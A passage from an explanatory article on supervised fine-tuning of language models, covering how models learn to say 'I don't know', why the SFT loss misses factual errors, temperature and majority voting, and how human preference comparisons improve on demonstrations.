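- The third got the same number of "I don't know" responses as the second, but without regard to which questions were unfamiliar. It said "I don't know" about equally often whether a question was familiar or not.

The third model was trained on as many examples of admitting ignorance as the second, but learned nothing useful from them. A developer is in roughly the same situation when they ask writers to include some answers that admit ignorance without telling them what the model knows. Schulman had expected this. According to The Decoder, he said that a dataset should include examples in which the assistant expresses uncertainty, challenges a premise or admits an error. He thought imitation could teach the model how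 to do these things, but RL would have to teach it when.

### Labels built from the model's own answers

Kang's second model shows that demonstrations can teach a model when to decline, if developers first find out which questions the model can answer. The test questions were new to the model, so it couldn't have memorised which ones to decline and must have used some internal sign of whether it had an answer.

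Gekhman and colleagues tried the same approach on their half-Unknown dataset, replacing the answers to Unknown questions with "I don't know". They report the share of test questions that the model answered and its accuracy on those. Multiplying the two gives the outcome for all the questions:

| Training labels and stopping point | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original answers, best stopping point | 43.0% | 57.0% | 0% |
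| "I don't know" for Unknown, best stopping point | 36.3% | 22.4% | 41.3% |
| Original answers, 50 epochs | 38.8% | 61.2% | 0% |
| "I don't know" for Unknown, 50 epochs | 34.4% | 21.2% | 44.4% |

At the best stopping point, the new labels removed about 35 wrong answers and about seven right ones per 100 questions. Accuracy on the questions the model answered was 61.8% at both stopping points, so the damage from long training mostly disappeared.

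A test that counts only right answers would still rank the relabelled model lower, at 36.3 against 43.0, so a developer who chooses models by that score will choose the one that guesses. If each wrong answer loses a point, the relabelled model scores 13.9 and the guessing model scores −14. Kang and colleagues used scores of this kind in their RL experiments, giving 2 for a right answer, −3 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. A guess with probability p of being right then has a higher expected score than abstaining only if 2p − 3(1 − p) is above zero, which means p must be above 0.6. When they scored abstaining at −3 as well, guessing always had the higher expected score, and the model guessed.

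At the best stopping point, the relabelled model declined 41% of the questions. Only about 36% of the question collection was Unknown, so it must have declined some that it could have answered. It still gave wrong answers to another 22%. Half of its training examples were "I don't know", more than the Unknown share of the collection, which may have made it too ready to decline. Goldberg had warned that a model could learn to overuse the phrase.

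*R-Tuning* has a similar aim but takes less compute, and it keeps the correct answers in the demonstrations. Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) had a base model answer each training question once and compared the result with the correct answer. They then built a demonstration from the question, the correct answer, and a follow-up asking whether the model was sure it had answered accurately from its own knowledge. The demonstration ends with "I am sure" if the base model had been right and "I am unsure" if it had been wrong. The fine-tuned model gives an answer and then says whether it is sure, and the software can withhold answers the model marks as unsure.

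A single attempt per question gives noisy labels. The base model in Gekhman's experiment named the capital of Toledo District correctly with some prompts and gave Belmopan with others, so one attempt would label that question more or less by chance. R-Tuning also keeps training the model on correct answers it can't produce on its own, which Gekhman and colleagues found harmful in long runs. Zhang's team trained for only one epoch, so the harm should be slight.

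A variant of this method marks questions as unsure without using the correct answers. It samples ten answers to each question from the base model and computes their entropy, which is 0 when all ten agree and rises as they vary. It then marks the half of the questions with the highest entropy as unsure. This generally worked better than the original method, so consistent answers are a useful sign that the model can answer a question correctly. The sign fails when the model gives the same wrong answer all ten times, because the entropy is then also 0.

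These labels are all specific to one model. Suppose developers label 100 questions for a model that can answer 60 of them correctly, and write "I don't know" for the other 40. If they reuse the data for a larger model that can answer the same 60 and 20 more, then 20 examples will teach it to decline questions it can answer. For a smaller model that can answer only 40 of the 60, 20 examples will teach it to guess. Developers can reuse the questions and correct answers, but they have to run the new model on every question and assign the labels again. This took Gekhman and colleagues more than 15 million model runs for one dataset. They report that Meta nevertheless took care to match the fine-tuning examples for Llama 3 to what the models had learned in pretraining.

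Training on another model's responses doesn't avoid the problem. Goldberg pointed out that when developers train an open model on ChatGPT's answers, the two models know different facts. The open model learns to make up an answer when only ChatGPT knows the fact, and may learn to abstain when only the open model knows it. Schulman expected small models trained this way, such as Alpaca, to hallucinate more.

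### New topics and longer answers

For abstention to be useful, it has to work on subjects that the demonstrations didn't cover. Zhang and colleagues tested this by training on half of the subject areas in a dataset and testing on the other half. They used MMLU and ParaRel, a set of factual questions, and ranked each model's answers by how confident the model was in them. The score, called average precision, is higher when right answers rank above wrong ones, and 100% means that all of them do. These are the scores on the new subjects:

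| Base model | ParaRel, ordinary SFT | ParaRel, R-Tuning | MMLU, ordinary SFT | MMLU, R-Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA-3B | 68.4% | 69.4% | 26.1% | 24.8% |
| LLaMA-7B | 78.1% | 74.6% | 66.4% | 68.7% |
| LLaMA-13B | 64.1% | 77.3% | 67.4% | 77.4% |

R-Tuning scored higher in four of the six comparisons, and only the largest model gained much. Average precision also rises when a model answers more questions correctly, so some of the gains may not come from getting better at identifying questions it can't answer correctly.

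The researchers then trained on a mixture of five datasets and tested on questions from a sixth, HaluEval, where R-Tuning again scored higher than ordinary SFT. They conclude that knowing when to refuse is a general skill that improves with more varied training tasks. The evidence supports some transfer from one set of questions to another, and more in larger models, but it comes mostly from questions with short answers, where the whole response is either right or wrong.

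Longer answers usually mix facts the model knows with facts it doesn't. Schulman's extreme case was a single error in 100 lines of code. Replacing the whole response with "I don't know" would discard the correct lines too. Kang and colleagues note that a suitable demonstration would have to omit only what the model doesn't know, and would be expensive to collect.

Researchers fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on existing biographies and on plot summaries of books and films, without demonstrations of declining or saying it did not know. They used an automatic fact-checker to count the true and false statements in its output. In its biographies, 47% of the statements were true, and in its plot summaries, 45% were. For less familiar subjects, the model gave about as much detail, but more of it was false. When asked for the premise of *Sam and Friends*, a puppet series, it wrongly described a small, yellow,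 furry dog who lives with a boy named Jimmy.

After further training with RL, the model answered that *Sam and Friends* was a series of short films featuring puppets, and gave no other details. A person could have written that answer as a demonstration, but only after finding out how little this model had learned about the series. If a model had already learned the characters and the plots, the same demonstration would train it to leave them out.

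## Why the loss cannot tell a good response from an excellent one

Before InstructGPT, several of the same OpenAI researchers trained models to summarise Reddit posts, starting with SFT on human-written summaries. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) explains that they went beyond SFT because they wanted good summaries, while SFT maximises the probability of human-written text. That objective does not distinguish important errors, such as made-up facts, from unimportant ones, such as a different choice of synonym.

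### A synonym and a wrong date

Suppose a user asks how old the Eiffel Tower is, and the writer answers "It was completed in 1889." Two models each assign probability 1 to every token in this answer except one. Model A splits its probability evenly between "completed" and "finished", and model B splits its probability evenly between 1889 and 1887, the year construction began.

| | "completed" | "finished" | "1889" | "1887" | Loss (nats) | Wrong answers |
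|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.693 | none |
| Model B | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.693 | half |

Each model gave one written token a probability of 0.5, so each has a loss of ln 2. The correction is also equally strong. In model A, the loss pushes the logit of "completed" up by 0.5 and that of "finished" down by 0.5. In model B, it does the same to "1889" and "1887". A person marking the two answers would ignore the wording and correct the year.

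In a longer response, the loss can even fall while the answer gets worse. Suppose the response has 200 tokens, one of which is the year. Further training lowers the loss on each of the other 199 tokens by 0.01 nats, about the effect of raising a probability from 0.5 to 0.505, for a total of 1.99 nats. It also lowers the probability of "1889" from 1 to 0.14, which adds 1.97 nats. The total loss is slightly lower, but the model now usually gives the wrong year.

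### Fresh wording and stock phrases

The loss also depends on how conventional a response is. Here are three one-sentence explanations of inflation. Their equal length of 12 tokens is a simplification, and the typical probability per token is invented.

| Answer | Typical probability per token | Loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| "Inflation is why the same banknote fills less of your basket each year." | 0.3 | 14.4 |
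| "Inflation is a general increase in the level of prices over time." | 0.6 | 6.1 |
| "Inflation is what happens whenever the economy grows faster than it should." | 0.7 | 4.3 |

Many readers would find the first answer the most helpful, but it has the highest loss. The last answer is wrong, but it has the lowest loss because it resembles many other sentences about economics. A test set from an inventive writer will therefore give a higher loss than one from a dull writer, even if the model's own answers to both sets of questions are equally good.

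The most probable response is not necessarily the best one. Beam search looks for the most probable response by extending several partial responses at once and keeping those with the highest total probability. Stiennon and colleagues note that such methods can improve the output considerably but can also lead to repetition. Repeated text is easy to predict, so a repetitive response can have a high probability.

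### Training on good responses raises worse ones too

A demonstration never includes a bad response for contrast. SFT can therefore make a bad response more likely without any term in the loss registering it. Consider how the probability of two answers about the Eiffel Tower might change during training (the numbers are again invented):

| | Before SFT | After SFT |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of starting "It was completed in" | 0.01 | 0.20 |
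| Probability that "1889" follows | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Probability that "1887" follows | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Probability of the whole right answer | 0.005 | 0.12 |
| Probability of the whole wrong answer | 0.003 | 0.05 |

Training made the model less likely to choose 1887 as the year. But the full wrong answer became about 17 times as likely, because the model now answers questions in this form far more often. Most of what SFT teaches about format applies equally to right and wrong answers.

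In *ORPO*, Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024) looked for this effect in a real model. They used HH-RLHF, a dataset from the AI company Anthropic in which crowd workers chose the better of two replies from an AI assistant. They fine-tuned OPT-350M, a small language model, on only the chosen replies. During training, they also measured the log-probability of the rejected replies. The log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected replies rose together, and those of the rejected replies were sometimes higher.

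Hong and colleagues attribute this to the form of the loss, which contains only the written token at each position and so puts no direct penalty on the others. Raising the written token's probability still lowers those of its competitors, but only at positions in the chosen reply. Once a rejected reply departs from the chosen one, each of its later tokens follows text the model was not trained on. How training changes the probabilities of those tokens depends on how changes to the shared parameters carry over, and replies in the same conversation usually have much in common.

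A rise in the probability of rejected replies is not harmful in itself. A base model gives most of its probability to text that isn't an assistant's reply, and even a mediocre reply is better than continuing the prompt with another question. Hong and colleagues accept that SFT should move the model towards dialogue. They object that it doesn't separate better replies from worse ones while doing so, and they add a penalty for rejected replies to correct this. The experiment used one small model and pairs of replies that were often close in quality, so it shows that the effect can happen but doesn't measure how large it is in a modern assistant.

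### How often models rank the better response higher

The same comparison is possible for any model whose probabilities are available. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, took pairs of responses with a recorded preference and calculated how often a model gave the preferred one the higher probability. They call this share the model's ranking accuracy, which would be 50% for random guessing.

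They tested more than a dozen open models, including three from one family that show the effect of successive training stages. These are Mistral-7B, a base model; Zephyr, the same model after SFT; and Zephyr after a further stage of direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses without a separate reward model.

| Source of the preferences | Mistral-7B | Zephyr after SFT | Zephyr after DPO |
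|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, crowd workers' choices | 52.9% | 49.5% | 50.9% |
| AlpacaFarm, several human ratings per pair | 53.2% | 54.5% | 54.3% |
| Stanford Human Preferences, votes on Reddit | 44.3% | 43.9% | 42.5% |
| Synthetic Instruct, pairs written by models | 93.5% | 94.3% | 95.1% |

The researchers drew 1,000 pairs from most of these datasets, so the sampling error is up to about three percentage points either way. Within that margin, neither stage of training made much difference. Scores were high only on Synthetic Instruct, and the base model already did well there. Perhaps the better response in those pairs is so clearly better that it also reads more like ordinary competent text.

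These figures use the average log-probability per token. With the total log-probability instead, most scores fall below 50%, and those on the Reddit votes fall to about 24%. Every extra token lowers the probability of a response, and people often prefer the longer one. Suppose the preferred response has 100 tokens with a typical probability of 0.5, and the other has 50 tokens with a typical probability of 0.4. The preferred response has a total loss of 69 nats and the other 46, so the model ranks the preferred response lower even though it predicts that response's tokens better.

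Zephyr's SFT data did not come from these datasets, so the table doesn't directly test whether training on preferred responses helps. Chen and colleagues therefore fine-tuned several pretrained models on the preferred responses, and ranking accuracy did not rise significantly. They found this unsurprising, because SFT on those responses gives the model no information about how they compare with the rejected ones.

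The ranking a model has after SFT is also hard to change later. Before DPO starts, suppose the model's log-probability for the worse response is c nats higher than for the better one. Chen and colleagues prove that DPO has corrected the ranking only once its own loss on that pair satisfies

DPO loss ≤ −ln σ(βc)

σ is the same function as in the reward model's loss, and β controls how far the model may move from its starting point. The loss on every pair starts at 0.693. With β at 0.1, it has to fall to 0.313 if c is 10, but to 0.0067 if c is 50, and a difference in length alone can make c that large. When the researchers trained Pythia 2.8B, another open model, it ranked fewer than 10% of its initially misranked pairs correctly by the time validation loss reached its minimum.

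Low ranking accuracy doesn't mean that these models give bad answers. On HH-RLHF, the base Llama-2-7B had a ranking accuracy of 52.1% and its official chat version 52.0%, yet the chat version is a far better assistant. Ranking accuracy is measured on pairs of texts from another source, and the model may never output anything like either text. Chen and colleagues don't recommend it as a measure of quality. They found that during DPO, ranking accuracy and an AI judge's ratings of the model's own responses improved together at first, but later ranking accuracy kept rising while the ratings fell.

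The low scores show that a response's probability is a poor measure of its quality. In Hewitt's test, the base Llama-2-7B could distinguish the response written for a request from one written for another request about 80% of the time. But on most of these datasets, when both responses fit the request, the models did little better than chance at choosing the better one.

### When held-out loss and human judgement disagree

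Developers normally stop training when the loss on held-out demonstrations starts to rise. At OpenAI, Ouyang and colleagues trained the SFT models for InstructGPT for 16 epochs, even though that loss was lowest after one. The extra epochs improved both the reward model's scores and labelers' ratings of the output, so the team chose the final SFT model by its reward score on held-out requests. They chose among versions of the FLAN and T0 models the same way.

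Choosing by reward score also has a weakness, because the reward model only estimates what people prefer. It predicted the choices of the labelers who supplied its training data about 72% of the time, and those of other labelers about 70% of the time. Labelers agreed with one another at a similar rate, so its score was roughly as informative as one more labeler's judgment. The human ratings matter more here because they are separate evidence that the later models were better.

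Zhou and colleagues came to distrust the loss for the same reason when they trained LIMA. They tracked perplexity on 2,000 held-out answers from Stack Exchange and had ChatGPT grade the model's own responses at different points in training. Perplexity and the grades both rose with more training. The usual rule of keeping the version with the lowest perplexity would have selected one of the versions with the lowest grades, so they picked a version by hand.

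Perplexity and response quality both rose as training continued, so their correlation doesn't show that higher perplexity makes responses better. The perplexity was also measured only on Stack Exchange data, which supplied less than a third of the response tokens in LIMA's training data, and ChatGPT's grades depended partly on layout. Still, OpenAI found the same pattern with human ratings and a different dataset, and so did Baseten with judges built for specific tasks.

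A few badly predicted tokens can account for much of the rise in held-out loss. Suppose a held-out response has 100 tokens, and after one epoch the model's loss is 0.8 nats on each, or 80 in total. After several more epochs, the loss on 90 of the tokens has fallen to 0.3, but on the other ten the model now assigns high probability to a different word, and the loss is 7. The total is now 97, which is 21% higher, although the model predicts 90% of the tokens better than before. The total would be the same whether the ten different words are synonyms, in which case a reader will see an improvement, or incorrect dates and doses.

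### If the model matched excellent writers exactly

A serious defence of the loss is that, averaged over many writers, it is lowest only when the model gives every response the same probability that the writers do. *Rethinking DPO* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025) similarly describes the loss on preferred responses as a KL divergence from the distribution of those responses to the model. If the match were exact and all the writers were excellent, the model's responses would be as good as theirs. Model B could not exist, because no excellent writer dates the tower's completion to 1887. It would not matter that the loss cannot distinguish important errors from unimportant ones, because no errors would remain.

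Neither condition holds in practice. Writers vary in skill, and even if a developer hired only the best, the model still wouldn't match them exactly. Most datasets have one response per request, so the model has to estimate how other writers would have answered. It also lacks some of the facts that the writers know, as Gekhman's experiments showed, and it can't match a writer who gives the right year if it hasn't learned which year is right.

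Once the match is inexact, more writers don't solve the problem of the synonym and the date. Suppose half of all writers use "completed", half use "finished", and all of them give 1889. The lowest possible average loss is 0.693 nats. Here are two models that fall short of it:

| | Wording | Probability of "1889" | Loss above the minimum | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model C | 0.9 "completed", 0.1 "finished" | 1 | 0.511 | none |
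| Model D | 0.5 each | 0.6 | 0.511 | 40% |

Model C only overuses one verb, while model D gives a wrong date in two out of five answers. Yet their responses are equally far from the writers' as measured by the loss, which is the only measure SFT uses.

The loss also penalizes some very bad output only lightly. A model could reproduce the writers' range of responses exactly nine times out of ten and output nonsense the tenth time. Every response a writer might give would then have 90% of the probability it should have, so the loss would be only −ln 0.9, or 0.105 nats, above the minimum. A second model never outputs nonsense, but it assigns a probability of one in ten billion to a particular response that 1% of writers give. Its loss is 0.174 nats above the minimum. The loss is averaged over what writers wrote, so leaving out a rare good response can raise it more than adding a lot of nonsense.

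A near match does offer some protection, and a standard result called Pinsker's inequality gives its size. If D is the KL divergence for whole responses, then

model's share of bad responses ≤ writers' share + √(D/2)

With a divergence of 0.02 nats, the model's share of bad responses can exceed the writers' by at most 10 percentage points. At 2 nats, the limit is 100 points, which guarantees nothing. For a response of 200 tokens, 2 nats is only 0.01 nats per token. Developers can't easily check whether a model is that close, because the loss they measure includes the entropy of the writers' responses, which they don't know.

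### What a low loss can predict

The loss works well for detecting failed runs, such as those in O'Neill's experiments whose learning rate was too high. It also comes closer to measuring quality when the response is very short. If the whole answer is "1889" or "Positive", the loss falls only if the model gives more probability to the correct answer, because there is no other wording to predict.

For long mathematical solutions, the loss can predict how well a later stage of training will go. In *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) studied which SFT models do best after RL on problems with checkable answers. They fine-tuned Llama3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-NeMo-12B-Instruct on solutions written by other models, varying the number of examples and epochs, then ran RL on each resulting model. They measured accuracy on seven sets of maths problems before and after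 RL.

The table compares three ways of predicting the models' final ranking: accuracy after SFT, loss on held-out solutions, and Pass@64, which is the chance that at least one of 64 attempts at a problem is right. It gives the rank correlation between each predicted ranking and the actual one, where 1 is a perfect prediction and 0 is no better than chance.

| Measured after SFT | Llama, one dataset | Mistral, one dataset | Llama, different selections of data | Mistral, different selections of data |
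|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| Held-out loss | 0.94 | 0.90 | – | – |
| Pass@64 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.98 |

Held-out loss after SFT predicted performance after RL better than accuracy after SFT did, even though accuracy is what the developers ultimately wanted. With more epochs of SFT, accuracy usually kept improving while held-out loss rose, as OpenAI and LIMA's developers had found with other measures of quality. But models whose loss had risen a lot gained less from RL. In one comparison, a model trained for eight epochs was better after SFT than one trained for two, but clearly worse after RL.

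A likely reason is that RL can reinforce a correct solution only if the model sometimes produces one. Pass@64 measures this directly. A model that solves a problem in four attempts out of 256 has an accuracy of 1.6% but a Pass@64 of 69%, so RL has correct solutions to reinforce. Heavy repetition of the same demonstrations makes a model more confident in one way of continuing. That can raise its accuracy immediately, but the model then samples fewer alternatives during RL, and the same overconfidence raises the held-out loss.

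On this reading, held-out loss was a good guide to how much variety the model had left, but not to how good its responses were. OpenAI also followed SFT with RL when it trained InstructGPT, so an earlier SFT model might have been a better starting point than the late one it chose. However, Kang and colleagues tested only mathematics, and InstructGPT's RL used a reward model on open-ended requests, so their finding may not apply there.

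The dashes in the table mark comparisons between datasets, for which Kang and colleagues don't use the loss. If one dataset contains the shortest solutions and another the longest, their held-out examples differ too, and a set of short, conventional solutions gives a lower loss because it is easier to predict. There was also little difference to predict for a third model, Qwen3-4B, whose accuracy after RL was about the same whatever SFT it had received.

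The base model's loss on a dataset before fine-tuning may help with choosing data. Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025), in *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments Reveal How Data, Layer, and Training Factors Shape*, fine-tuned 12 base models of about 7 billion parameters on ten datasets, producing 1,070 models. Before training, they measured the perplexity of each dataset under each base model. Datasets with lower perplexity tended to produce larger gains on a range of tests, from mathematics and programming to open-ended requests. Perplexity predicted these gains better than either the length of the examples or their similarity in subject to the test.

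This perplexity measures how familiar the training text is to a model before fine-tuning, not how well the fine-tuned model predicts new demonstrations, so the result doesn't contradict LIMA's. It also doesn't show that predictable responses are better, because there were only ten datasets and they differed in many ways besides perplexity. Alpaca and UltraChat, whose responses came from OpenAI's models, gave consistent improvements, while LIMA's carefully chosen human answers did not produce large gains by comparison. Text from a model is often easier for another model to predict, so perplexity may partly have reflected whether a model or a person wrote the data.

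Harada and colleagues also tested their models straight after SFT, when easy data may look best. Kang and colleagues found that accuracy rose faster when they trained a model on only the shortest solutions, which were closest to what it already wrote, than when they trained it on a random selection. After RL, however, the model trained on the random selection was significantly more accurate.

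## What a model learns from writers of unequal skill

OpenAI had about 40 people write and judge responses for InstructGPT. In a group of that size, some people write better than others, and the SFT loss trains the model to imitate all of them in proportion to how much they wrote. If 80% of the demonstrations for some kind of request are good and 20% are excellent, the model with the lowest loss writes an excellent response 20% of the time and a good one the rest of the time.

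If a good response is worth 7 points and an excellent one 10, the best-fitting model averages 7.6. The excellent writers average 10.

### Making common responses more common

Developers can change these proportions without any more training, through a setting called temperature. When the model generates text, the software divides each logit by the temperature T before applying softmax. This has the same effect as raising every probability to the power 1/T and rescaling:

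pₖ(T) = pₖ^(1/T) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/T)

A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, and a temperature near 0 makes the model choose the most probable option almost every time. At 0.5, the formula squares each probability. If we treat the two kinds of response as single choices, 0.8 becomes 0.64 and 0.2 becomes 0.04, so the share of excellent responses falls from 20% to 0.04/0.68, or about 6%. The average score falls from 7.6 to 7.2. Raising the temperature to 2 would increase the share of excellent responses to 33% but also make typing errors and nonsense more likely.

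Excellent responses may become even rarer if they differ from one another. Suppose the 20% is split equally among four excellent responses, while the good writers all use the same stock response. At a temperature of 0.5, the four together get only 1.5%. Real software applies the temperature to each token instead of to whole responses, so the exact figures would differ, but a low temperature would still favour whatever is common, regardless of quality.

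### When a model beats its teachers

Sometimes the common choice is the best one, and a model can then do better than everyone it learned from. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, worked out when this happens. Suppose k people each supply an equal share of the data, and person i gives response y to request x with probability fᵢ(y | x). With unlimited data, the model with the lowest loss is their average:

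f̄(y | x) = (1/k) Σᵢ fᵢ(y | x)

If every response has a fixed score, this model's average score equals the average of the writers' scores, so it can't beat the best writer. At a low temperature, though, it picks the response with the highest combined probability, which works like a majority vote. Zhang and colleagues prove that the model beats the best writer at all sufficiently low temperatures if and only if this most common choice scores higher on average than the best writer.

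Suppose three people answer multiple-choice questions with four options. One knows history, one chemistry and one music, and a third of the questions come from each field. They guess at random outside their own field, so each person gets 50% right. Averaged over the three people, the correct option on a history question has a probability of (1 + 0.25 + 0.25)/3, or 0.5, and each wrong option has 0.167. A model that learns these probabilities also gets 50% right at a temperature of 1, but it gets everything right at a temperature near 0.

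Now suppose that, on every question, the two people outside their field share a misconception and choose the same wrong option. Each person gets only a third of the questions right, and the vote goes against the one who knows the answer:

| | Each person | Model, temperature 1 | Model, temperature 0.5 | Model, temperature near 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistakes scattered at random | 50% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
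| Mistakes shared | 33% | 33% | 20% | 0% |

Lowering the temperature helps when writers make different mistakes and hurts when most of them make the same one. It can't help in the example of good and excellent responses, because the most common choice there is only good.

Zhang and colleagues tested the theory on about a billion games from the chess site Lichess. They trained models with 50 million parameters to predict the text of the games, and limited each model's training data to games by players rated below a certain level. The text included the moves and the result, but not the players' ratings or the rules of chess. The researchers estimated each model's rating from 300 games against the chess program Stockfish.

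At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of around 1500. They exceeded the players' ratings only at low temperatures. A weak player may play sensible moves for most of a game and then make one blunder. If different players blunder in different ways, the sensible move remains the most common one in each position.

The details fit this explanation. In games played by the model limited to 1000-rated players, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice from 22.6% to 29.6%. By Stockfish's estimate, the chance of winning improved by about two percentage points per move on average but by more than five in some positions, and a few crucial moves accounted for much of the gain.

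The model trained on players rated up to 1500 didn't play better than the players it learned from. Zhang and colleagues suggest that its data lacked diversity. In common positions, these players varied their moves less than players in the weaker datasets did. On this account, a player rated 1000 resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but a player rated 1500 doesn't resemble a 2000-rated player who makes random mistakes. This is plausible, but three datasets are too few to confirm it, and varied moves don't necessarily mean scattered mistakes, because players who choose very different moves could still share a weakness.

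Lower temperatures also improved several language models' answers to questions about Wikipedia passages. These questions resemble chess positions in that one answer is clearly better than the rest. But 20 writers may each produce a different good joke for a wedding speech, and a vote among the writers could easily select the one everyone has already heard. Zhang and colleagues claim only that low temperatures remove errors, not that they produce solutions no human expert could devise.

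### Learning from judgements of summaries

Stiennon and colleagues tried to overcome the writers' limits by training on people's judgements. They first fine-tuned GPT-3-style models on 123,169 Reddit posts and the short summaries that the posters had added. Labelers then made 64,832 comparisons between pairs of summaries, and the researchers used these to train a reward model, which they used for reinforcement learning.

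Labelers compared each model's summaries with the ones the posters had written. They preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on comparisons 61% of the time, but those of an SFT model ten times as large only 43% of the time. Both models generated text at a temperature of 0, which had worked best in earlier tests, so the SFT model's 43% already includes whatever advantage a majority vote could give it.

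In one post, a 20-year-old was about to go on his first ever date, a bike ride to the beach. The summary from the 6.7-billion-parameter SFT model mentioned the date and the beach and asked what to bring and do. The summary from a model of the same size trained on comparisons also included that it was his first date, that they were cycling and that he was nervous. When labelers rated many summaries from 1 to 7, the model trained on comparisons gained most in coverage of the important information. It got a perfect overall score for 45% of its summaries, compared with 20% for the SFT model and 23% for the posters' own summaries.

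Summaries that cover more need more words, so length might explain the result. The researchers limited the posters' summaries to between 24 and 48 tokens, but the models trained on comparisons tended to write near the upper limit. To correct for this, they fitted a statistical model that predicted labelers' choices from which system wrote each summary and the ratio of the two lengths, then set the lengths equal. The preference for models trained on comparisons fell by about five percentage points, which would leave the small model at roughly 56%. The 6.7-billion-parameter model still won about 65% of the time, and length explained about a third of its lead over the SFT model of the same size.

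The reward model also detected errors that the SFT loss treats like any other change of wording. When labelers made small edits to improve summaries, the 6.7-billion-parameter reward model scored the edited version higher 82.8% of the time, nearly as often as other people preferred it (84.1%). When the researchers swapped people's roles in a summary, so that it attributed an action to the wrong person, the reward model scored the original higher 97.2% of the time. The reward model was biased towards longer summaries, however. When an edit improved a summary by shortening it, the model scored the better version higher only 62.6% of the time, while people preferred it 76.4% of the time.

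Probability was much less useful for judging the summaries. When both summaries in a pair came from models trained on comparisons, their probabilities under the SFT models predicted labelers' choices no better than chance. The reward models correctly predicted 62% of those choices.

### Is judging easier than writing?

These results suggest that people can recognise a better summary than they would write. A judge can also select from the variety that imitation only reproduces. If 20% of a model's responses are excellent, a perfect judge who picks the better of two will pick an excellent one 36% of the time, whereas lowering the temperature to 0.5 would cut the share of excellent responses to 6%.

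However, the writers were Reddit users adding a line or two to their own posts, while the judges were paid workers whom the researchers had trained, monitored and sometimes dismissed. A fair test would have had the same workers spend the same number of hours writing summaries, which Stiennon and colleagues say would have been too expensive. Their experiment therefore shows that careful judgements can improve on casual writing, but not whether careful writing would have done as well.

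Several of the same researchers ran a fairer test a year later. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, had the same trained labelers write summaries of book passages and compare summaries by a model. They trained one group of 6-billion-parameter models on demonstrations alone and another on a mixture of demonstrations and comparisons. Making a comparison took about a third as long as writing a demonstration, so the last column below gives the time saved:

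| Demonstrations and comparisons | Demonstrations alone | Which model was better | Labeler time saved by the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 of each | 10,000 | About equal | 33% |
| 10,000 of each | 20,000 | The mixture, by a significant margin | 33% |

Up to a point, a demonstration helped about as much as a comparison, although it took longer to write. After 10,000 to 20,000 demonstrations, more of them added little, while more comparisons continued to help. Wu and colleagues conclude that comparisons are more efficient once the model reaches a certain quality. That makes sense, because a choice between two bad summaries shows little about what a good one looks like.

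Models trained on comparisons didn't surpass human writers on the harder task of summarising a whole book. The models summarised passages, then summarised those summaries until only one remained. Labelers who had read the books rated more than 5% of the best model's summaries 6 out of 7, but on average they rated human summaries much higher. The model's summaries often read like lists of events.

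People also disagree when they judge. In Stiennon's project, two labelers chose the same summary about 72% of the time. The researchers picked out one hard case, a post by a bride who feared she would cry while trying on wedding dresses because her mother had left when she was 14. Four of seven labelers chose a summary that inaccurately said she had doubts about trying on dresses but also mentioned her problems with the bridal party. The other three preferred one that was accurate but gave little idea of the whole post. In general, taking the majority choice of three labelers raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%, so voting can remove some scattered mistakes from judgements too.

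### Meta's demonstrations for Llama 2

Touvron and colleagues reached a similar view of writing and judging while training Meta's Llama 2 chat model. They started with public instruction data, but much of it was too uniform or too poor. Results improved markedly when they set aside millions of these examples and used a few thousand better ones commissioned from outside companies. Annotators at these companies wrote both the requests and the responses. Meta stopped after 27,540 demonstrations because it judged that tens of thousands were enough.

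The vendors' work varied in quality, and models trained on data from different vendors or platforms could perform very differently. Touvron and colleagues give no figures for this, so it's hard to tell whether the vendors whose data produced better models hired better writers, gave better instructions or sent more varied requests.

The Llama 2 team compared 180 responses written by annotators with the SFT model's own responses by hand. To their surprise, the model's were "often competitive" with the human ones, so they put more of the annotation effort into preference comparisons. They eventually collected over 1.4 million of these, more than 50 for each demonstration.

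The finding may reflect the writers' skill as much as the model's. One of the two demonstrations that Meta printed as examples is a poem for memorising the first ten chemical elements. It is usable, but its second line is "Helium is second for balloons to have fun!" A large model could probably match that without being good at poetry.

Touvron and colleagues say that even capable annotators differ a lot in how they write, and that SFT teaches the model the whole range, including the worst responses. They also say that the skill of the best annotators limits the model's performance. People can still judge work that they couldn't have produced, as someone who can't paint can criticise a painting. Touvron and colleagues credit RLHF with the cases in which language models write better than human annotators.

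Their point about the worst responses follows from the loss, but the skill of the best writers is a less strict limit than they suggest. A model that imitates the writers exactly won't match the best of them, since it averages over everyone. But the chess models show that sampling at a low temperature can make a model play better than every player it learned from. An assistant also starts with what it learned in pretraining, which may include a great deal that its writers don't know.

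### Replacing hurried demonstrations

For *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision* (2025), Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt recruited online workers to write responses to 1,000 requests from the Alpaca dataset. They asked the workers to spend only one or two minutes on each response, to imitate tasks that are too hard for people to demonstrate well. Most of the responses were shorter than those GPT-4 had written for the same dataset.

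The researchers then used a base model with 70 billion parameters to improve the demonstrations. Each round had four steps:

1. They split the demonstrations into two halves and fine-tuned a separate copy of the base model on each.
2. Each copy wrote new responses to the requests in the half it had not trained on.
3. Workers spent 30 to 60 seconds comparing each new response with the existing one.
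4. Where workers preferred the new response, it replaced the old one, up to a limit of 10% of the dataset per round. The researchers then fine-tuned the base model again from the start on the revised data.

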